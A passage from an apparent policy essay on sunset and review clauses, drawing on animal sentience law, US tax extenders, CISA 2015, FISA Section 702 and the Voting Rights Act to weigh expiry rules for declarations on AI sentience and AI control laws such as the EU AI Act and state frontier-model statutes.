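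The reviewers had assessed the animals against eight criteria, including whether they trade off pain against other needs. The evidence was much weaker for some members of the groups, such as certain shrimps, than for octopuses, but Parliament included all of both groups. A legislature could similarly recognise a whole type of AI system based on its best-studied examples. But behaviour is weaker evidence in a system trained on human writing, since the system may reproduce human descriptions of pain without feeling any.

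In 2021 scientists assessed the evidence and politicians then decided what to do, as in the American programmes. The Act did not make this a regular process, because it lets the minister add invertebrates but does not require the minister to consider new evidence.

That gap now matters for insects, which farmers raise for food and animal feed. On 26 November, Veit (2026) published an open letter in *Breaking News* in which 126 academics and professionals asked ministers for a clear process to decide when new evidence should lead to a formal review. They cite a 2024 declaration by nearly 600 academics that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are sentient.

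The committee had already made the same request in a January 2026 opinion, in which its members Meredith and Hawkins (2026) recommended clear processes for reviewing evidence of sentience. The committee's chair then told a House of Commons committee that the opinion was not a formal report under his own committee's statutory powers and so did not require a government response. The British government can therefore change the list but has no duty to review the evidence, the reverse of the American highway agency's position.

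Meredith and Hawkins also show that recognition can achieve little by itself. In 2026 the Animal Welfare Act 2006 still did not cover crabs or octopuses. Researchers could perform painful procedures on crabs without the licences they would need for octopuses. In its November workplan, the Animal Welfare Committee (2026), a separate advisory body, still listed a review of the welfare of crabs and their relatives as a later project.

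### Speed and democratic authority

Delegation saves time only when the person who holds the power wants to use it. Parliament itself added the crabs and octopuses, and because a suitable bill was already before it, the change became law little more than five months after the scientific report appeared. Ministers can add more animals with only one vote in each House, which should be faster than passing a new statute, but they have not done so in the four and a half years since.

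The main objection to delegation is that an elected legislature should decide who counts in law. Parliament's approval votes only partly meet this objection, because members normally cannot amend the regulations and very rarely reject them. The strength of the objection depends on what the regulations would do. If ministers added insects to the 2022 Act, the government would have to consider insect welfare when making policy, but farmers would face no new penalty. Adding insects to the 2006 Act could expose farmers to prosecution. A legislature can reasonably delegate the first decision more freely than the second.

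British ministers can add animals to the list but cannot remove them, so Parliament would have to pass an Act to correct a mistaken addition. That is acceptable when recognition has modest effects. An American state could similarly let an agency exempt a type of AI system from a declaration of non-sentience. Courts could then consider evidence about that system, but the exemption would give it no rights.

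The state would have to draft such a power carefully, because state courts often require legislatures to give agencies a standard to follow, and some may not let agencies amend statutes at all. One solution is to write the declaration so that it excludes any system on a list kept by the agency. The statute would then define when a system belongs on the list, for example when an independent panel finds a realistic possibility that the system can feel.

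*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards, which give regulators more discretion, may on balance be better than rules that specify what information should prompt action, because AI systems can change abruptly and a drafter may choose an indicator that soon becomes irrelevant. This is a good reason not to put a particular test for sentience into a statute. But British ministers already have wide discretion over insects, and nothing has required them to consider using it.

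A drafter can keep that flexibility and still make the government respond. The law could require a scientific panel to report every few years on whatever evidence it considered relevant. If the panel found a realistic possibility of sentience, the minister or agency would have six months to propose a change or publish reasons for refusing. Elected legislators would then vote on any change with serious legal effects. They would also have to settle any disagreement about whether a machine's feelings matter morally, because scientists have no special authority on that question.

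## Guarding against capture, accidental lapse and routine extension

Once a law has a date for a new vote, the groups with the most at stake can prepare years ahead and may shape the renewal to suit their own interests. Legislators may also miss the date and accidentally let a law most of them support lapse, or they may extend the law each time without reconsidering it.

### Why renewals attract lobbyists

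Suppose ten companies share a tax break that costs the Treasury $15 million a year. Each company gains $1.5 million, enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, while each of 150 million taxpayers loses ten cents. The companies will organise to keep the tax break, and most taxpayers will never hear of it.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that an expiry date makes this imbalance worse. Legislators can threaten to repeal a permanent tax break unless the companies that benefit support them, but the companies know that repeal is hard. The threat is much more credible when the tax break will end unless legislators act. Campaign finance law adds to the effect. It caps what a donor may give at one time, so a company can give more in total when a law needs repeated renewal than when it is permanent.

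Congress uses expiry dates heavily in tax law. Its staff listed 251 tax provisions due to expire between 2009 and 2020, 69 of them in 2010 alone, while similar lists from the early 1990s each had fewer than twenty. Provisions that Congress repeatedly renews are called tax extenders, and Kysar cites an estimate that they are worth about $30 billion a year to "a few special interests." Asked why the extenders were not permanent, a member of Congress replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist explained in 1995 how to profit from them, saying that if you warn the client that even six months will be hard to get and then strike a deal for a year, the client "thinks you're a hero" and signs on again.

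These remarks are only two anecdotes, and the $30 billion is the size of the tax breaks, not the amount of lobbying the expiry dates add. To measure that, researchers would have to compare lobbying over temporary and permanent tax breaks of similar value. Kysar explains that Congress had another motive for the dates, because a temporary tax cut looks cheaper under its budget rules. Congress also sometimes drops the dates, as it did in 2015 when it made the research credit and several other extenders permanent.

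George Yin, another tax scholar, objects that legislators who pass a permanent law can then raise money by offering another. Kysar replies that each legislator has only a few groups with enough at stake to pay well, so a law that those groups keep paying to renew is worth more to the legislator than a new law for somebody else. The reply seems right for tax breaks but less clearly right for moral questions, where many of the people who lobby hardest have no money at stake.

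A review has probably been captured if nearly all the witnesses at the renewal hearing benefit from the law and the renewed text has new exemptions that only they wanted. Lobbyists can also influence which laws face renewal. A 1977 bill in Congress would have made every federal programme come up for renewal every five years, but interest groups persuaded its sponsors to leave out tax breaks.

### When renewal makes lobbies tell the truth

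Renewal votes may also do some good. Gersen argues that companies have less reason to mislead legislators who can punish them at renewal. Frank Fagan turns this argument into a formal model in his thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, using Gersen's case study of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and builders warned that banks would not lend on uninsured property. Congress promised that the government would pay 90 percent of insured losses from a terrorist attack above each insurer's deductible. Insurers knew far more than Congress about how much risk they could carry, and they had a strong incentive to understate it. So Congress limited the programme to three years and ordered the Treasury to assess it before it expired.

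The Treasury surveyed insurers and policyholders and reported in 2005 that the programme had worked, but that insurers could now carry more of the risk. Congress renewed it on tougher terms. The deductible, which had started at 7 percent of an insurer's premiums, rose to 20 percent by 2007, and the government stopped covering several kinds of insurance. If the law had been permanent, the original terms might have stayed in place, leaving taxpayers with more of the risk.

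The programme began as a good example of learning through renewal, but later renewals support Gersen and Fagan less well. In 2007 Congress extended it for seven years and widened it to cover domestic terrorism. At the end of 2014 one senator's objection caused an accidental lapse of twelve days. The 2019 extension, which runs until the end of 2027, was close to routine, because Congress made few changes and passed it inside a large spending bill.

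The threat of non-renewal deters a lobby from exaggerating only if its expected loss from being caught exceeds what it gains. Suppose a law is worth 10 to an industry in each term, and exaggeration wins it provisions worth an extra 4. If legislators have a 50 percent chance of discovering the exaggeration before the renewal vote, and would then drop the law, the industry's expected loss is 5, so it does better to tell the truth. If the chance is only 20 percent, the expected loss is 2, and the industry does better to exaggerate.

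An AI company that told legislators its systems could not feel would run almost no risk of being proved wrong within ten years, even if the claim were false. But if it said that ending a declaration of non-sentience would cost the industry a billion dollars, economists could test that. Renewal can therefore deter false claims about costs much better than false claims about sentience.

Kysar doubts that legislators learn much even in easier cases, because people change their behaviour when they know a law may end. For instance, taxpayers rush to use a tax cut before it expires, which makes the cut look more effective than a permanent one would be. A company might likewise avoid citing a declaration of non-sentience in court until legislators had renewed it, so that reviewers would find no sign of harm.

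She also disputes Gersen's view that temporary laws suit new risks because people overreact to them at first. People may underreact instead, since they tolerate dangers they are used to, discount distant losses and accept evidence that fits what they already believe. The long delays in regulating lead, asbestos and cigarettes fit this pattern. Most people first knew AI systems as useful tools, so the first mistake about AI suffering may well be to ignore it. An expiry date on a declaration of non-sentience would help correct that mistake, but one on a rule against cruelty could make it worse.

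Kysar therefore argues that legislators should presume against temporary laws, though less strongly in emergencies and experiments. A declaration about AI sentience has little in common with a tax credit, and no business needs it extended to survive. Her argument supports protecting the declaration's renewal from lobbyists more than it supports making the declaration permanent.

### Who would organise around AI status

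Developers would have the most money at stake, because their businesses depend on owning and copying their systems. Most would probably want a ban on AI personhood renewed, though some might welcome a form of personhood that moved liability from the company to the system. Insurers would care mainly about who pays for damage and whether that party has any assets. They would probably lobby over the liability clauses and ignore the declaration about sentience, unless the two came up for renewal together.

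Religious groups fit the economic account poorly, because renewal would bring them no money. Some believe, as the sponsor of Ohio's bill does, that only human beings bear the image of God, and their members vote. Believers could also favor protecting AI systems, as many favor protecting animals from cruelty. AI welfare advocates are few and have little money, and they may need the companies' permission to study the most advanced systems.

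AI systems could also lobby on behalf of their owners. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal generated 7.7 million with simple software. Today's AI agents could write a different letter for every supposed constituent and track renewal dates in fifty states. In the months before a vote, a company could also set its chatbot to tell users that it feels nothing.

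Cheap lobbying would also help small groups, since advocates who cannot afford an office in every state capital could still send each committee a well-prepared brief. But lobbying would probably still favour renewal, because any AI systems that can feel would gain most from a lapse and cannot lobby for themselves. Legislators may therefore be less likely to correct a mistaken declaration than a mistaken tax break, even if the declaration has an expiry date.

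Fagan argues that an election between the first vote and the renewal may make capture harder, because more legislators take part in the decision overall and a lobby has to win over more people. That is another argument for a sunset term of at least four years in a state like Ohio.

### Laws that lapsed although most legislators wanted them

A lapse is accidental, as the term is used here, if a majority would have renewed the law in some form in a separate vote. The lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fits this definition well. The act, which Congress gave a ten-year term, protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or with the government.

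| Expiry date | What Congress did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | On 12 November, extended the Act to 30 January 2026 | Six weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | On 3 February, extended it to 30 September 2026 | Four days |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it in advance to 11 December 2026 | None |
| 11 December 2026 | Had not extended it by the end of November | Not yet known |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the dates of the first gap, and a later post on the site's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* page gives the dates of the second. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill.

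Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself, and a House committee voted unanimously to extend it to 2035. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has used the expiry date as leverage in a different dispute. He refuses to support a long extension unless Congress also restricts how officials may press social media companies to remove posts. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he cancelled a committee meeting that was expected to take up a renewal. Much of his anger is with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the Act's initials but is separate from it.

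Supporters have kept the Act in force by attaching short extensions to funding bills, so its renewal now depends on whether Congress can agree on the budget. The first expiry date made this almost inevitable, because 30 September is also the last day of the federal financial year. Funding runs out again on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Senator Mike Rounds expects another stopgap until February or March. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). A ten-year renewal is in the House version of that bill but not the Senate version.

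The gaps did less visible damage than the warnings suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) said that without the Act, private exchanges of information and the market for security services "may collapse". But sharing continued during the first gap, although companies had to reassess their legal risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). In February Congress made the Act's renewal retroactive to its original expiry date, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had seen little change, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. That harm is harder to notice, and it would continue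 even if Congress met every future deadline.

Repeated short extensions also make a lapse more likely. If a legislature has a 5 percent chance of missing any one deadline, a law with a deadline every year has about a 40 percent chance of lapsing by accident at least once in ten years, compared with 5 percent for a law with a single deadline. A drafter should treat a series of extensions of a few months each as an early sign of trouble, especially if they all depend on another bill.

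### Section 702 and a lapse that stopped nothing

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Congress has set an expiry date each time it has renewed the power since 2008.

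Those dates gave critics regular opportunities to demand reform. When Congress renewed the power in April 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into the statute. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The drop can't all be due to the renewal, because the FBI had adopted those rules before Congress put them into law. But an agency has a reason to fix its worst practices before a vote it knows is coming.

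In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by only ten days, during which campaigners for a warrant requirement hoped to win more support (Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*). A later Act moved the expiry date to 12 June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democrats refused to extend the power (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*). A House vote failed, and the power lapsed for the first time (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*). Some members voted no on the merits, because they wanted a warrant requirement. But the dispute over Pulte was about who would run the agencies that month, and it ended the legal basis for a programme that many of his critics supported.

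Collection continued anyway, because a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps existing orders valid until they expire. A special court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply with existing instructions and remain protected from lawsuits. If Congress does not act by March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause.

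The transition clause gave Congress nine more months, and more than half of that time has passed without agreement. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees joined the push for renewal before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates want major reforms first and expect to have more influence in the new Congress. By 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to put the renewal in the defence bill. Because surveillance has continued, neither side has had to compromise quickly.

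### Laws that legislators renew without rethinking

According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, most of the American sunset laws of the 1970s failed because legislators rubber-stamped extensions as each law expired. The signs of routine extension are that legislators re-enact the same text, rely on old findings and never say what would persuade them to stop. Canada's repeated postponements on assisted dying are a milder case, since ministers gave a new reason each time.

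In November 2005, for example, nearly 56 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The government used the time to fund a national research programme of about thirty projects on the crops' risks and benefits. In 2010 Parliament extended the moratorium to 2013 so that the programme could finish. The researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. Parliament then extended the moratorium to 2017, and later to 2021, 2025 and 2030, which will bring its total length to twenty-five years.

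The extensions may still reflect what Swiss voters want. Many farmers value the country's reputation for unmodified food, and some people object to genetic modification whatever its risks. The Swiss constitution requires lawmakers to respect the "dignity of living beings", and in 2008 a federal ethics committee considered how that applies to plants. Safety research could not settle such objections, so if they were the reason for the ban, Parliament had no good reason to keep calling it temporary. The moratorium suited politicians because neither side had to admit defeat, and each extension postponed an argument about what the ban was for.

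The same could easily happen to a declaration that AI systems cannot feel. Legislators might fund research, receive a careful report and renew the declaration for reasons the report had not addressed. One Swiss extension did at least lead to a narrower question when Parliament asked the government in 2022 to propose separate rules for plants bred with newer gene-editing methods.

The American Voting Rights Act of 1965 shows that routine extension can undo a good law. Many southern states had used literacy tests and other devices to keep Black citizens from voting. The Act required the worst offenders to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. Its formula covered places that had used such a test and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election.

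| Year of the Act or renewal | Length of term | Elections in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 years | 1964 |
| 1970 | 5 years | 1964 and 1968 |
| 1975 | 7 years | 1964, 1968 and 1972 |
| 1982 | 25 years | No change |
| 2006 | 25 years | No change |

Before Congress renewed the expiring parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2006, its committees gathered more than 15,000 pages of evidence on discrimination. The renewal passed 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. But the House rejected an amendment to base the formula for which states were covered on recent elections, and Congress kept one that would have relied on 1972 data until 2031. A new formula would have forced members to argue over which states to include, and might have split the large majority.

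In 2013, the Supreme Court struck the formula down by five votes to four in *Shelby County v. Holder* because it did not reflect current conditions. In Mississippi, for example, 6.7 percent of Black adults were registered to vote in 1965, but by 2004 76 percent were, a higher rate than among white adults. The requirement for federal approval remains in the statute, but without a formula it applies to almost nobody. On the day of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked. Congress has never agreed on a replacement.

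The four dissenting judges had good evidence that the old formula still picked out roughly the right places. The places it covered held less than a quarter of the country's population but accounted for 56 percent of successful lawsuits over racial discrimination in voting since 1982. Congress could have used that record to write a new formula, which would have been much easier to defend in court, but it kept the old one.

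### Safeguards and their costs

Giving clauses different expiry dates lets legislators judge each on its merits, and prevents anyone from using a popular clause to save a bad one. But each extra date is another deadline to miss and another occasion to lobby. In one study that Kysar cites, the need to renew expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. If four clauses each have an independent 5 percent chance of lapsing by accident, the chance that at least one will lapse is about 19 percent. Losing one clause would do less harm than losing all four at once, so staggering the dates need not raise the expected loss. Two dates, one for clauses about status and one for practical duties, are probably enough for most bills.

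Drafters should also keep expiry dates away from the end of the financial year. This has a drawback too, because a funding bill can extend a law whose renewal one committee chair has blocked, as happened with the cybersecurity Act. A law that expires at another time needs some other way to bypass the chair.

A drafter can guard against accidental lapse with a short automatic bridge, which continues the law for, say, six months if the legislature has not voted by the expiry date. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a sunset clause produces a net loss of 0.5 if the chance of accidental lapse is 10 percent. If a bridge cuts that chance to 2 percent, the clause produces a net gain of 3.1. But a bridge also makes delay easier. If it also reduces the chance that legislators correct a mistake from 0.6 to 0.4, the net gain falls to 1.1.

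The delay over Section 702 suggests that nine months is too long. A good bridge would operate only once, and not at all if either house had voted against renewal, so that it could extend a law legislators forgot to renew but not one they had rejected. It could also preserve only part of the law. Section 702's transition clause, for example, keeps existing orders in force but allows no new ones, so pressure to decide grows as the orders expire. A bridge adds little to a declaration about AI sentience, because an accidental lapse would harm almost nobody.

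The cybersecurity Act would probably have a long-term renewal by now if any senator could have brought one to a floor vote after a fixed period in committee. The same rule would not have saved Section 702, because the House did vote and the renewal failed.

The vote on renewal should also be separate from votes on other legislation. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 organisations opposing any renewal of Section 702 as part of the defence bill, since members could not then reject the surveillance power without rejecting the whole bill. Many state constitutions, including Ohio's, make separate votes easier to secure by limiting each bill to one subject, though courts often define a subject broadly. However, a separate bill is easier to defeat, so this safeguard reduces routine extension at some risk of accidental lapse.

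**Disclosure of lobbying.** Federal law requires lobbyists to register only when their work passes certain thresholds, and Kysar notes that a group can stay below them by spreading its spending over several short campaigns. A renewal clause could instead require a public register naming everyone who pays to influence the vote, starting a year before the law expires. Legislators should also know who paid for mass submissions and whether people or AI systems wrote them. Disclosure works only if someone reads the register. The public seldom does, but journalists and rival lobbyists will. This helps somewhat when both sides have money, but less when one side consists of beings that cannot speak for themselves in law. The rules should exempt very small contributions so that paperwork does not keep small advocacy groups from taking part.

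A review panel can easily exclude people with shares in an AI company, but it is much harder to find people who understand the most advanced systems and have never worked for a developer or taken its money. The panel could question company scientists as witnesses without letting them write its conclusions. Anyone who has thought seriously about whether machines can suffer is likely to hold a moral view on it, so the panel should include people who disagree with one another, and it should publish their reasons.

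Sometimes a reviewer with an opposing stake is better than a neutral one. The Treasury would have had to pay for losses from a terrorist attack under the insurance programme, so it had good reason to question what insurers told it. No public body has a similar reason to question a declaration that AI systems cannot feel. A legislature could pay an independent advocate to make the best case against renewal, as some legal systems pay advocates for people who cannot instruct a lawyer.

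**A duty to publish what was learned.** In June 2026 the court order authorising the latest year of surveillance under Section 702 was still secret, although two leading senators had asked in April for its release. A drafter can require such documents to be published some months before the renewal vote, with redactions where necessary. But publication is not enough, as the Swiss research programme and the 15,000 pages on voting discrimination show. The statute should also make legislators state whether the evidence still supports each important definition or finding in the law. In 2006 this requirement would have drawn attention to the part of the Voting Rights Act that most needed work.

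Limiting the number of extensions is the most direct remedy for routine extension. If Switzerland had allowed its moratorium on growing genetically modified crops only two extensions, Parliament would have had to choose by 2017 between banning them permanently and allowing them. But a limit has serious drawbacks. A legislature that is still unsure when the last extension ends may make the law permanent just to avoid a lapse, and then nobody will have to review it. Evidence may also arrive a year after the final decision. And a simple majority can repeal the limit at any time.

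For a question as open as AI sentience, it would be better to make each extension harder than the last. The first might need only a simple majority. The second might also need a published answer to the reviewers, and the third might also need the support of 60 percent of each house. Legislators could still keep a declaration when they had good reason to, but they could not renew it out of habit.

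## Choosing expiry and review rules for laws on controlling AI

If an AI control law lapsed by accident, even briefly, some of the harm it guards against could happen in the gap, and no later vote could undo it. By contrast, almost nobody would suffer from the accidental lapse of a declaration that AI systems cannot feel.

When the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapsed for six weeks in 2025, companies went on sharing information and Congress later restored the Act. A lapse of the same length could have lasting effects if the law forbade developers to publish the weights of any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A developer would have time to publish them during the lapse, and people would keep their copies after the legislature restored the rule.

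With the illustrative figures used earlier, a sunset clause gains 5 from corrected mistakes and loses 1 to administration, so it is worthwhile only if the expected loss from accidental lapse is less than 4. The chance that the law is sound and lapses by accident is 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.0375. The clause therefore does more harm than good if the harm from a lapse exceeds about 107, only slightly more than the 100 at stake if a mistaken law stays in force. If a lapse would do harm of 1,000, the clause produces a net loss of 33.5.

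A duty that starts two years late leaves the same gap as one that lapses for two years, so drafters should judge delays and lapses the same way. But restrictions can cause permanent losses too. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) blame barriers to nuclear power for air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The possibility of irreversible harm therefore does not settle whether to restrict AI, but it does mean that drafters should ask what effects each clause would leave behind if it ended.

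### What expiry would do to each kind of provision

| Provision | Example | Effect of expiry | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective duty | Developers must report serious safety incidents | The safeguard ends | Developers |
| Permission or exemption | A company may test a product outside the normal rules | The normal rules apply again | People those rules protect, and the company's rivals |
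| Pause or ban | Nobody may train models above a certain size | Training may resume | Developers closest to the limit |
| Block on other governments' laws | States may not regulate AI | States may legislate again | People who want state rules |

An expiry date is a poor fit for a protective duty, because the companies it binds can afford to lobby against renewal. A legislature can usually do better by keeping the duty in force and requiring regular reviews. If the duty can pass only with an expiry date, it needs the kind of automatic bridge described earlier.

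An expiry date works much better on a permission. The company with the permission must ask for an extension, and it has the records of how its product performed. If it cannot show that the product was safe, it must again follow rules the legislature has already approved.

A pause is harder to time. If it expires on a fixed date, the danger may remain, but an indefinite pause could deny people new medicines long after the danger has passed. It would be safer to set conditions for ending the pause, like those proposed for a ban on digital minds, provided the legislature votes periodically on whether those conditions are still right.

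A federal block on state AI laws prevents states from trying different rules and learning from the results. When the block expires, states can choose their own rules again but don't have to adopt any particular one, so an expiry date usually does little harm. Companies may then face several sets of rules, but Congress can still replace them with a single standard.

### Should permissions expire sooner than protections?

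These differences suggest that, as a rule of thumb, permissions should expire more readily than protections. One objection is that protections can entrench the companies they regulate. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.4 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.02 percent at one with $10 billion. The larger company might lobby to keep the audit because it burdens a rival. That is a reason to review what a duty costs and who must comply with it. An expiry date would not necessarily help, since the larger company could also lobby for renewal.

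Protections can also become obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become too high to cover the systems it was written for. A drafter can put an expiry date on the threshold and make the duty permanent, provided the law states which models the duty covers if the threshold expires before a new one is set.

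A more serious difficulty is that some permissions protect people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in their systems. If that permission expired, discrimination would be harder to detect. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's protection from lawsuits is another example.

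The rule of thumb is therefore only a starting point. A clause can safely expire if the law that would replace it is acceptable and the people who would lose from its expiry can ask for renewal. Most permissions granted to companies meet both conditions, but most duties that protect the public do not.

Illinois's Freedom of Information Act gives people access to government records, but it exempts some of them. Its exemption for data from police licence-plate readers ends in July 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, adds a similar exemption for AI companies' reports of safety incidents but gives it no end date. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, and it protects details that an attacker could use. But a report that is dangerous to publish this year may be harmless in ten years, when researchers could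 still learn from it. The law could instead make each report public after a fixed period unless an official found a continuing risk.

### How the EU keeps its AI Act up to date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses most of the tools described so far. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems for hiring or policing. Its review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and on its enforcement by August 2031. It must propose amendments "if necessary", but the Act has no expiry date and stays in force whatever the reviews find.

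The European Commission published the first annual review in May 2026 as its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. Most of the governments consulted saw no need to change the lists, largely because enforcement had not begun and they had little experience to judge by. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents, most of them known from press reports. The incident data ended in May 2025, so the newest evidence was almost a year old.

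The review still found that nothing in the Act banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Twenty-seven days after the Commission sent out its report, the European Parliament approved the omnibus, which bans these systems from 2 December 2026. The report came too late to have started this change, but it gave legislators an official finding to rely on.

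Only new legislation can change the list of banned uses, but the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses under a delegated power. To add a use, it must find that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection.

That delegated power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the term ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power beforehand. Either body can also revoke the power at any time or block a particular change.

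A normal sunset clause would require both bodies to vote for renewal, so a crowded timetable could leave the Commission unable to respond to a new danger. Automatic renewal avoids this while letting either body end the power by itself, but it means nobody has to think about renewal. Ending the power would also end the annual review of the two lists, which lasts only as long as the power does. Legislators who wanted to take the decision away from the Commission would therefore need to preserve its duty to look for gaps.

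The Act also sets a threshold for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then faces extra duties. The Commission must change the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original one. An outdated number is less dangerous because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities, including after an alert from a scientific panel.

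The omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). It also delayed the rules on high-risk systems. Most of those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

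The Commission had proposed ending this delay for rules on uses such as hiring six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Legislators kept only the final date. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the public will not get the rules sooner if the standards are ready early.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but other systems have no such deadline. A company that begins selling a hiring system in November 2027 could still sell new copies of the same design in 2035. Legislators could have accepted the delay but limited its effects by giving the exemption an end date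 for all systems.

### What American states have written

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on the most advanced AI models. The Illinois governor signed the latest on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The laws' heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

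California's SB 53 has the most detailed revision clause. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The state's official list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date for this duty. But the department can only advise, so the definitions change only if the legislature passes a new law.

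One version of California's *SB 1047* would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with the approval of a new board. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million test later to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Regulators need to be able to change thresholds to keep up with technology, but start-ups may want a guarantee that regulators can't change them. A law could meet both needs by letting the agency change the technical threshold while leaving the revenue threshold to the legislature.

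SB 53 also gives the department criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to tell before training a model whether the law will cover it, and outsiders should be able to check. These criteria favour a compute threshold, because developers can estimate computing power before training but can measure a model's abilities only afterwards. However, computing power is also the measure most likely to go out of date.

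If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need half as many in 2027 and would fall outside the definition in all three states. By 2030 it would need about 6 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the EU's threshold as well. The opposite problem would arise if computing became much cheaper and many ordinary models passed the threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

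The Illinois bill, as engrossed, requires an annual report, starting in January 2029, that includes any recommended updates to the law. Large developers must have independent audits from 2028, so the first report could draw on a year of audits. Developers also pay for administering the law, which makes it harder for a later legislature to stop the reviews by cutting the agency's budget. New York has assigned oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which will also report every year.

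The similarity of these laws may discourage revision. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the shared template as a national standard in practice. If California alone lowered its threshold, developers would face different definitions in different states, so they would probably oppose the change. The three states could reduce this problem by commissioning one technical review and voting on its recommendations in the same year.

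Among these states, only Utah set a repeal date for its AI law. The 2024 AI Policy Act was to end in May 2025, but the legislature later moved the date to July 2027. The Act created an office that can temporarily relax rules for companies testing new products, and it required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. An expiry date suits the power to relax rules, but the case for ending the disclosure duty on the same day is much weaker.

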